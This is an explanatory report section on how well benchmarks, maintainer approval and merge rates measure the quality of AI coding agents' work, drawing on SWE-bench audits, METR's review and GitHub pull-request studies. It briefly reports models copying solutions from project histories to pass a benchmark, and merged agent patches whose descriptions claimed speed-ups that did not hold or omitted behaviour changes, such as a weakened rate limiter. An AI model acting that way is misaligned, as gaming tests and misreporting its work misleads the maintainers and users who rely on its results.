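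In some of these tasks, the instructions contradict the hidden tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one whose instructions specify a single space where the hidden test requires two.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little. On others, a model may have guessed what the tests required or reproduced an answer from its training data.

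Auditors disagree about whether tests more often accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The company Datacurve reviewed attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and found that the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). These figures add up to about a third, the share of wrong verdicts given in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, so both must be shares of all the attempts reviewed. The tests would then understate agents' success rate by about 15 points. But the audit of 100 random tasks found lenient tests more often than any other fault, and Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16 points on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

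Much of this disagreement comes from which attempts each group examined. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which tend to reveal tests that are too strict. Yu and colleagues re-examined only patches that had passed, so they could find only tests that were too lenient. Datacurve looked at both, but it was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%.

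### Do rankings survive?

Someone choosing between agents may not mind if every score is too high, as long as the best agent still ranks first. Hardt argued that rankings usually hold up even when scores don't. METR's results allow a small test of this because they include an estimate of each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

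| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first either way, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. The rank correlation is about 0.46. METR warns that the time horizons are unstable because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks. The order of the middle three could therefore easily be due to chance. GPT-5's fall is more believable than the rest because it fits the maintainers' complaints about its code.

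Rankings changed less when researchers replaced weak tests with stronger ones. Across Yu and colleagues' 30 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82. The leading agent fell to fifth place, but the original top five were within 2.4 points of each other, much too close to rank reliably with 500 tasks.

Changing the whole benchmark can affect rankings more. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, partly because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. But on the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode, which also grades quality, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, less than half of Opus 4.8's score. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading,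 so this doesn't prove that quality explains the reversal. But it suggests being careful about using a test of whether code works to choose between two strong agents when the aim is code that people will merge. Large differences are safer to rely on. In METR's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at or near the bottom by either measure.

### What a pass rate tells someone who wants mergeable work

Before any adjustment, a maintainer would accept about 23% of the agents' patches in METR's sample, including 39% of those that passed the tests and probably around 4% of those that failed. Maintainers could therefore reasonably discard patches that failed, but they still needed to read those that passed before merging them. On a benchmark with as many faulty tests as SWE-Bench Pro, failure is also weaker evidence that a patch is unacceptable.

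A user with a new problem can't apply this filter, because the hidden tests come from a fix that someone has already written. The user has only the agent's overall score, and there is no reliable way to convert that into an acceptance rate. For an agent that scores 90%, subtracting METR's 24 points gives 66%, while multiplying by 58%, the adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers would merge, gives 52%. Both calculations assume that a new model's passing patches have as many faults as those of models from 2024 and 2025, and that the user's reviewers are about as strict as the four maintainers behind these figures.

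A project can better estimate how often it would accept an agent's patches by having its own maintainers review a few dozen of them, mixed with some human patches and with names removed. It should also let the agent respond to review comments, because neither SWE-bench nor METR's study measured how many of the rejected patches could have been merged after one revision.

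## Whether human approval shows that the work is good

METR checked benchmark tests against maintainers' verdicts, but reviewers make mistakes too, as Apple's did with the app whose sound switch did nothing. An approval rate mixes false approvals and false rejections with the quality of the work:

a = q·s + (1 − q)·f

Here *a* is the approval rate, *q* is the share of the work that is good, and reviewers approve good work at rate *s* and bad work at rate *f*. Suppose half of an agent's patches are good, and reviewers approve 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The approval rate is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%.

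If the reviewers get busier and start approving 35% of the bad patches, the approval rate rises from 45% to 52.5% (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35), although the quality of the agent's work hasn't changed. The merged code is worse, because good patches fall from 78% of approvals (0.35 / 0.45) to 67% (0.35 / 0.525).

Solving for quality gives the same correction that testers use for automatic graders:

q = (a − f) / (s − f)

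Someone who didn't know the reviewers had changed would put the old 20% and the new approval rate into this formula and conclude that 65% of the patches were good. METR's adjustment is the same formula with *s* set to 68% and *f* set to zero.

The denominator, *s* − *f*, measures how well reviewers tell good work from bad. In the first example it is 0.5, so an error of one point in the approval rate becomes an error of two points in the estimate of quality. If reviewers approve good and bad work equally often, the approval rate contains no information about quality. The formula simplifies, since work is rarely just good or bad and both *s* and *f* depend on the kind of task. But anyone who estimates quality from an approval rate is assuming values for *s* and *f*.

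### Merged speed-ups, measured again

A claim that a patch makes software faster is unusually easy to check, because anyone can time the old code and the new. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a sample of agents' patches. They started from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and identified 1,262 that fixed a performance problem. Six agents had written these for 582 projects by October 2025. The projects had closed 1,105 of them, merging 57% of those and rejecting the rest.

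The researchers then re-ran some fixes of each kind:

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the researchers chose them | Practical to run, and changed a test | Random draw from those reporting a measurement |
| Fixes that ran | 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Runs of each version | 12 at each of three workload sizes | 3 |
| Improvement held up | 18 | 6 |
| Smaller improvement | 3 | 4 |
| No clear improvement, or worse | 9 | 13 |

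The results for merged fixes (18 of 30) and rejected fixes (6 of 23) don't show that maintainers can spot the fixes that work. Qi and colleagues warn against comparing the two results because they chose the fixes differently and applied different standards. A merged fix had to make the code at least 5% faster and achieve any numerical improvement claimed in its description. Only ten merged fixes came with such a number, and four of those reached it. A rejected fix with a numerical claim needed only half of the claimed improvement, but for 16 of the 23 rejected fixes an AI agent had to make up the workload.

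Both samples are also small. If the 30 merged fixes were a random sample, the 95% interval around 60% would run from about 42% to 75%. They weren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. The result still shows that merging a fix doesn't guarantee that it works.

In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code also behaved differently from the old in a way the description didn't mention. One changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. After the change, it let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active. Since 18 fixes delivered their speed-up and 14 had an undisclosed change, between 4 and 16 delivered it without one.

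The tests that came with the merged fixes would rarely have helped a reviewer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests ran on the old code, they passed on it too, so they couldn't show that the fix had improved anything. In another pull request from the study, a new test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version already took only about 0.04 milliseconds.

The rejected fixes suggest that projects also turn down some good work. One that held up cut memory allocations to an eighth. But a fix can be fast and still wrong. Of the ten that held up at least partly, two broke something else. A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean that a maintainer found a fault. Nobody gave a reason in 61% of the 480 rejections, and someone asked for a measurement in only 3%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study of agents' work of all kinds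 in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. In some cases, another pull request had already solved the problem.

### The project's history with the agent

In Qi and colleagues' data, a project's record of merging agents' pull requests was the best predictor of whether it would merge a new one. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Projects that had seen the same agent before but merged none of its pull requests accepted 31%, while those that had merged at least 20 accepted 70%. The kind of problem, the presence of tests and the wording of the description made no detectable difference once the researchers compared similar cases.

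Part of this pattern may be sensible, because an agent could do better work in a project whose code suits it, and its past merges would then be good evidence about the next patch. But part of it comes from people approving their own agents' work. Pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally come from the account of the person running the agent, and that person made 81–95% of the merges. For instance, the owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it, with no comments. The fix was supposed to save the data behind a spectrogram so that zooming wouldn't recompute it, but for decoded audio the code checks a saved value that it never sets, so it recomputes the data every time.

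The content of a patch seems to matter somewhat. Deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes than in unmerged ones (0.26 against 0.15), which fits a preference for replacing code over adding to it. The researchers also showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same project and agent, with the outcomes removed, and it chose the merged fix in 33. This result may slightly overstate how good the maintainers' judgement was, because the merged version sometimes included changes made during review, and the outcomes may have been in the model's training data.

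Qi and colleagues also compared agents with people, using pull requests of every kind from five projects between January and June 2025:

| | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 1,059 | 953 |
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

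Overall, people's pull requests were merged twice as often as agents', but people merged many of their own without anyone's approval, which agents' accounts could rarely do. When only merges by someone else are counted, the two groups' merge rates are about the same. People still received approval more often, but the table can't show how much of that difference comes from better work.

One case from the project crewAI suggests that approval can depend on who proposes a change. The coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. The only response was a comment from other AI agents, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. In the formula, *s* was higher for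 the person than for the agent. This is a single case, and almost all of the agent pull requests in the five projects came from Devin, so other agents may fare differently. The researchers also found a similar pattern in a separate set of 358 performance fixes, where projects merged 40% of the agents' fixes and 79% of the people's.

### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

*s* and *f* can also change during a test. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people in the AIDev collection who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months. They divided the reviews into ten groups, ordered by how many the reviewer had already done. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code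 fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

These percentages are shares of reviews, not pull requests. More than half of the reviews in every group were comments without a verdict, and a pull request can receive several reviews before anyone decides. The rise is also smaller when comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, with approvals going from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved a larger share in their later reviews, 28% approved a smaller share, and the rest didn't change.

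Between January and June 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved agents' work more often and people's work less often, so they had not simply become more lenient with everyone. Approvals of human pull requests fell from 37.8% of reviews to 29.1%, and agents went from seven points behind people to about ten points ahead.

Yu, Jia and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' work was usually sound, or the agents improved. Their makers updated all four of the main agents during 2025.
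- **Workload.** Reviewers had more to get through and settled cases by approving them. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.
- **Habituation.** After many uneventful approvals, reviewers stopped looking as closely.

They favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation, mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as carefully. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, which weakens this evidence. Their statistical models are stronger evidence against justified trust. A reviewer's experience predicted approval but the date hardly did, which is hard to explain if the agents were simply getting better for everyone. However, someone who has worked with an agent for months may also have learned to give it clearer tasks, so the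 work they review would improve with experience too.

The formula shows how far apart these explanations are. If reviewers consistently approved 70% of good work and 20% of bad work, a rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would mean that the share of good work had grown from 16% to 45%. If that share had stayed at 16% and reviewers still approved 70% of good work, the same rise would mean that they had gone from approving 20% of bad work to approving 37%. Yu, Jia and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they couldn't tell which explanation was closer to the truth.

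There is also evidence that people review AI-written code more thoroughly than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated. That analysis doesn't compare a reviewer's first months with later ones, so reviewers could have started out strict with agents and relaxed over time. The extra rounds may also mean that the AI-generated code had more faults to discuss.

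### Merges that nobody visibly reviewed

Many merges appear to involve no reviewer. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests, merged and unmerged. They found no recorded review for 61% and reviews only by AI agents for another 23%. People had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%.

A maintainer can read a patch and merge it without leaving a comment, so the true share with human review is higher than the share with visible human participation. Low visible participation doesn't seem to be specific to agents' work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of comments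 on people's work. Counting comments therefore overstates how much of the agents' code people evaluated.

Review is more common in open-source projects for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. People who run whole fleets of agents were the clear exception, with a review rate below 30%.

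Merging without review brings *s* and *f*, the approval rates for good and bad work, closer together. Suppose a project reviews half of an agent's patches, approving 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad, and merges the other half unread. Overall, it approves 85% of good patches and 60% of bad ones. The gap between the rates shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25, so any error in the measured approval rate becomes an error four times as large in the estimate of quality. A live approval test should therefore count only decisions by an identified person other than the one who ran the agent.

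### What happens after a merge

If reviewers approve bad work, some of it should cause trouble later. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett looked for such trouble in 4,505 merged agent pull requests, each of which they could follow for 30 days. They searched for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a model judge then checked whether each one repaired a fault introduced by the original change. A person rechecked a sample of the judge's positive verdicts and found that 90% were right.

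By this measure, 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. Over a shorter period for which the researchers also had human data, the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). So agents' merged work is probably somewhat more faulty than people's, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

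The 4.5% figure is a poor estimate of how much bad work reviewers approve, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and repaired. If projects fix four in five bad merges within a month, about 6% of merged work is bad; if they fix one in five, 22.5% is. Many of the failed speed-ups in Qi and colleagues' sample would never be counted, because nobody has a reason to complain about code that is no faster than before.

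Comparing agents with people avoids part of this problem only if projects find and fix both groups' faults equally often, and they may not. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work came from the agent that had done the work. If asking an agent for a fix takes little effort, people may have it repair small faults that they would have left alone in a colleague's code.

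Researchers can also look for faults directly in the merged code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examines 1,210 bug fixes by agents that were merged into 206 Python projects. It compares the code before and after each fix using SonarQube, a program that searches code for likely problems without running it. SonarQube found new problems in 190 of the fixes, or about 16%. Most were maintenance problems, such as repeated text or functions that are hard to follow, but 23 were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program.

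Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge doesn't reliably reflect code quality. Their data partly support this, since a standard tool found faults in merged fixes. But they didn't examine rejected fixes or human ones, so it is unclear whether reviewers filtered out worse code or whether people's bug fixes would have been any better. These studies of merged code also overlap, because they all use versions of the AIDev collection. It covers public projects with at least 100 stars and mostly agents from 2025, so the figures could be quite different inside a company or with agents from late 2026.

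### Two committees, the same papers

Expert reviewers disagree a good deal even when they take care and don't know who did the work. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Committees accepting papers at random at the conference's usual rate would have disagreed on about 36%.

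In the first NeurIPS experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates such disagreement by using ordinary review records to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers per committee, its simulation for 2021 also gives about 23%.

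Some developers have presented accepted papers as evidence that their agents can do research. Kirgis and colleagues mention the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana. Reviewers for a conference workshop assessed three of its papers and scored one above the acceptance threshold. If reviewers accept 15% of bad papers, the chance that at least one of three bad papers gets in is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%.

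Nobody knows the real false approval rate at such conferences, and having two committees isn't enough to find it. The 2014 results give two facts: each committee accepted about 26% of the papers, and both accepted the same 13%. Assuming that the committees made their errors independently, these facts give two equations:

q·s + (1 − q)·f = 0.262

q·s² + (1 − q)·f² = 0.133

There are three unknowns, so many combinations of values would produce the same amount of disagreement. For example, 41% of the papers may have been good, with committees accepting 56% of those and 5% of the bad ones. It is also possible that only 16% were good and that committees accepted 83% of those and 15% of the bad ones.

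Cortes and Lawrence also point out that consistent decisions can still be wrong. Two committees that picked papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. To check roughly whether the 2014 decisions were right, the researchers counted each submission's citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers the researchers could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure influence more than quality, but the results suggest that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at choosing among strong ones.

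### Using several reviewers

The table shows what extra reviewers would do to the example at the start, where half of the work is good, if they made their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Good work approved | Bad work approved | Good share of approved work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 49% | 4% | 92% |
| Two of three reviewers must approve | 78% | 10% | 88% |

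Requiring two approvals rejects most of the bad work but also half of the good work, so it suits a hospital better than a test of what an agent can do. Using the majority decision of three reviewers improves both error rates but costs three times as much as using one reviewer.

Real reviewers don't err independently, because they often overlook the same things. The 2014 data give an idea of how much this matters. Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for generally harsh or generous reviewers, into a part that reviewers of a paper share (1.28) and a part peculiar to each person (1.27). Averaging over *k* reviewers divides the second part by *k*, so the expected correlation between two panels' average scores is:

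correlation = 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/k)

This gives a correlation of 0.50 for one reviewer, 0.75 for three and 0.83 for five, so each extra reviewer adds less. The actual committees had at least three reviewers per paper, but their correlation was only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their agreement look more meaningful than it was. If so, collecting verdicts before the reviewers talk would help.

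Who the reviewers are also matters. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites earlier studies of human-written code that found more defects after release in parts of the software where less of the code had been reviewed, or where more of the reviewers lacked expertise in that code. These are correlations, and those parts may have been harder to begin with.

### Hiding who did the work

Blinding addresses cases like the two deleted lines in crewAI, where the same change did better under a person's name. But it doesn't make reviewers consistent. The 2021 committees didn't know who had written the papers and still disagreed on 23% of them.

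In a private review, testers can remove the names. In a live project, they would have to submit agents' and people's patches through similar accounts, with the maintainers' consent. If those accounts were new, both groups might get low approval rates that reflect the accounts more than the patches, because projects are wary of strangers. In Qi and colleagues' data, projects merged only 3 of 48 performance fixes from accounts with no recognised connection to them, although most of those accounts were agents' own. With new accounts, the comparison between agents and people would still be fair, but neither rate would show how an established contributor would do.

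### Planting work of known quality

Testers can measure *s* and *f* directly by mixing in work whose quality they already know. METR used human-written patches as the known good work. Measuring *f* also requires known bad patches, preferably plausible ones, such as agents' patches that passed a benchmark's original tests but failed stronger ones. None of the studies of live pull requests above included known bad patches, so their false approval rates remain unknown.

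Precise estimates take a lot of planted work. Suppose reviewers approve 45% of 200 patches from an agent, 70% of 50 planted good patches and 20% of 50 planted bad ones. The formula puts the share of good work at 50%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of all three rates:

standard error² = [var(a) + q²·var(s) + (1 − q)²·var(f)] / (s − f)²

Each variance is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of patches. This gives 0.00124 for the agent's patches, 0.0042 for the planted good ones and 0.0032 for the planted bad ones. The resulting standard error is about 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 72%. With 200 planted patches of each kind, it would still run from about 34% to 66%. The approval rate alone has a much narrower interval, 45% give or take 7 points, only because that interval leaves out the reviewers' errors.

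Someone also has to make sure that the planted bad patches never reach users, and the reviewers should agree to the test beforehand. But reviewers who know that some patches are planted may check more carefully than usual, which would make the measured *f* lower than in everyday work.

### Checking again later

Projects can also track what happens to work after they merge it. A month is a reasonable minimum, since about half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. Their method would miss a reversion that wasn't labeled as a fix, so a test should count reversions as well. It should also track human work merged in the same projects over the same period, because the rate for agents means little without that comparison. If 4.5% of merged patches need a fix, a sample of 30 has a 25% chance of containing none that do.

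Some kinds of work can be checked right away. Qi and colleagues' simpler procedure for re-running a fix meant to speed up code used one container (a sealed-off environment for running software) and took at most 30 minutes per fix. A maintainer can also ask the agent for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Only 2 of the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran came with a test that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

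## Whose tasks each test represents

A score is an average over a set of tasks, so it describes performance only on tasks of that kind. A SWE-bench score covers old bugs in 12 Python projects. A merge rate on GitHub covers the changes that people chose to give an agent and then submit. Neither is a random sample of the work that a company or a profession needs done.

### Which jobs benchmarks cover

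*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. It used O*NET, a US government database of what people do in 1,016 occupations, which are grouped into 23 job families such as management or legal work. It also used 41 skills from O*NET, such as getting information.

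The team sampled 10,288 of the tasks. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and picked every kind of work and every skill that matched. Two people checked a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

Programming tasks far outnumber the rest. They belong to computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Comparing benchmarks with all jobs exaggerates the mismatch, though, because nobody expects a software agent to lay bricks. A fairer comparison is with other work that people do mostly on computers, so the team had a model label each occupation's duties as digital or physical. Three largely digital fields barely appear in the benchmarks:

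| Field | Digital share of its work | Share of benchmark tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmark designers choose tasks for convenience, favouring work with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Managers' work often has neither. The tasks also cover skills unevenly, for similar reasons. Many test getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the team weights each job by how much the skill matters in it. Very few test dealing with other people, which most jobs involve.

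Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%). GDPval's 220 public tasks alone cover 11, while SWE-bench covers three. This measure is generous because a single task is enough for a family to count as covered.

Coverage also doesn't show whether the tasks are as hard as the job. To measure complexity, the team divided the logs of agents' work into steps and counted them. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had no more than six steps. Even in software, where agents have had the most practice, they succeeded far less often on tasks with more steps.

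The study gives every sampled task the same weight, which isn't how people use benchmarks. ColBench, a set of synthetic tasks, contributed 860 tasks to the sample and GDPval only 220, but a buyer may give GDPval far more weight. Not everyone needs a test that matches national employment, either. A company that sells a coding agent needs one that matches its customers' requests, and SWE-bench may match those better than GDPval does. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better programming can help agents with other work. Their figures matter most to people who want to use benchmark scores to forecast how agents will affect jobs in general.

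Live tests aren't necessarily broader than benchmarks. The GitHub studies cover only software, and Utah's pilot covers only prescription renewals. But the pilot's cases are real requests from the kind of patients the system is meant to serve, so its sample is close to the right one for Utah's decision.

### How people choose live tasks

Several people's choices determine which of an agent's work on GitHub gets counted. A developer picks a job for the agent, often one that looks suitable, then reads the result and may ask for changes or abandon it. Outsiders don't see the abandoned attempts. The remaining patches often go to the developer's own project or to one whose maintainers welcome agents, and a project's history with agents strongly predicts whether the next patch gets merged.

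*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 projects. The researchers found the pull requests by searching GitHub for the line "Generated with Claude Code", so they missed any where the developer had deleted that line. The pull requests date from February to April 2025, the product's first two months. For comparison, the researchers took the same number of human-written pull requests by the same people in the same projects.

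| | Made with Claude Code | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged ones that needed no further commits | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that projects merged about 46% of all the Claude Code pull requests exactly as first submitted, compared with 53% of the human ones. Even then, the developer may have corrected the agent's work before submitting it.

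This comparison is better than most because it uses the same people and projects, but the developers still chose which jobs to give the agent. Among merged pull requests, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. Documentation and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) were also more common with Claude Code. A rejection isn't always the agent's fault. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, five existed only to trigger a project's automated checks, and for 59 nobody gave a reason.

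The 83.8% merge rate is consistent with the much lower rates from unaided single attempts, such as the roughly 23% that maintainers accepted in METR's review. Suppose an agent produces a mergeable patch in 40 of 100 attempts, and the person running it discards 52 of the 60 bad ones. The project receives 48 patches and merges the 40 good ones, a merge rate of 83%, even though the agent succeeded in only 40% of its attempts. Choosing suitable tasks and revising patches after review would raise the merge rate further.

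A developer who will supervise the agent closely can learn more from the 83.8%, though that figure leaves out the time other developers spent on the discarded attempts. A company that wants to give an agent its whole backlog without supervising it would be better served by the results from single attempts.

### Merge rates by task and by agent

People also give different agents different work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests from the AIDev collection, made by five agents. It included only those that a project had merged or closed and that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed.

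Projects merged 84.0% of routine maintenance changes and 82.1% of documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements. Part of the difference may reflect how closely people review each kind of change, since a mistake in documentation rarely breaks anything.

The agents' workloads varied a lot. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 22.3% of Claude Code's, while more than half of Claude Code's were new features. No agent had the highest merge rate for every type of task. OpenAI's Codex led on bug fixes (83.0%) and refactoring, Claude Code on documentation and new features, and Cursor on tests. Some of these leads rest on small samples, such as Claude Code's 92.3% on documentation, which comes from about 13 pull requests.

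Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in acceptance, which is too strong for bug fixes. Projects merged 83.0% of Codex's fixes and 45.6% of Devin's, a 37-point gap that is wider than the range of acceptance rates across task types. The researchers made 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on the same type of task. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, six differences were significant, and five of them were on bug fixes.

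### When the worse agent has the better score

Differences in workload can make the worse of two agents look better. In this invented example, each agent does 100 tasks:

| | Documentation | Bug fixes | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 12 of 20 succeed (60%) | 84% |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) | 52 of 80 succeed (65%) | 71% |

In an example of Simpson's paradox, Agent B is five points better at both kinds of work, but its overall score is 13 points lower because most of its tasks are bug fixes.

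One repair is to give both agents the same mix of tasks on paper:

weighted rate = *w* × documentation rate + (1 − *w*) × bug-fix rate

Here *w* is the share of documentation in the chosen mix. When *w* is 0.5, agent A gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75% and agent B gets 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 65 = 80%. Agent B is five points ahead whatever *w* is. A buyer can set *w* to match the firm's own backlog. If only 10% of the backlog is documentation, the buyer can expect 63% from agent A and 68% from agent B, so agent A's 84% would have been 21 points too high.

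Weighting makes the estimate less precise when an agent has done few tasks of one kind. Agent A did only 20 bug-fix tasks, so its weighted rate of 75% has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 3.7 points for its unweighted rate of 84%.

This can be tried on real data. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) applies looser rules to the same AIDev collection and reports the number of pull requests and the merge rate for each agent on each type of task. The second column below weights those merge rates by the mix of work across all five agents. The last column gives the rates that Pinna and colleagues found with their stricter rules.

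| Agent | All pull requests | Same, weighted to a common mix | Closed pull requests that someone else reviewed or commented on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 83% | 83% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65% | 65% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 59% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 54% | 53% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 43% | 68.0% |

Weighting by task type barely changes the results, so the mix of task types explains very little of the difference between these agents. The paradox did not occur here, though it is a real danger.

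The rules for counting pull requests matter much more. They raise Copilot's rate from 43% to 68%, putting it ahead of Devin. Rahman and colleagues divided merged pull requests by all those submitted, so those still open counted as failures. Excluding open ones probably raised most of the rates. Codex's rate fell instead, perhaps because the stricter rules removed many of its merged pull requests that had no discussion. In the full collection, 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments.

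Claude Code's merge rate is 59%, 72% or 84%, depending on the study. The highest figure comes from Watanabe and colleagues, who dropped 176 pull requests because they couldn't find enough human-written ones by the same person in the same project. This probably removed many newcomers and left people who had already contributed to the projects.

### Assigning tasks at random

Weighting corrects only for differences that someone has recorded. The label "bug fix" covers both a typo in an error message and a fault that takes a week to find. If one agent gets more of the typos, weighting by task type won't correct for that. The people running the agents differ too, as do the projects.

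Random assignment deals with all of these at once. A company lists its tasks before anyone knows which agent will do them, then tosses a coin to assign each one. On average, both agents get the same share of documentation, hard bugs, strict reviewers and careful users. The company should count every task it assigned, including abandoned ones, because leaving those out would reintroduce selection.

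Even if agents A and B each got half documentation and half bug fixes, each would need about 1,090 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap, according to the formula used earlier for benchmark comparisons. Comparing the agents within each type of task and then averaging the results reduces this to about 950, because it removes the variation between documentation and bug fixes.

Randomising makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people put on the list. If they keep some work off it, the result may not apply to that work.

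### METR's productivity experiments

METR had this problem when it used random assignment to measure whether AI helps experienced open-source developers. In its original experiment, from February to June 2025, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

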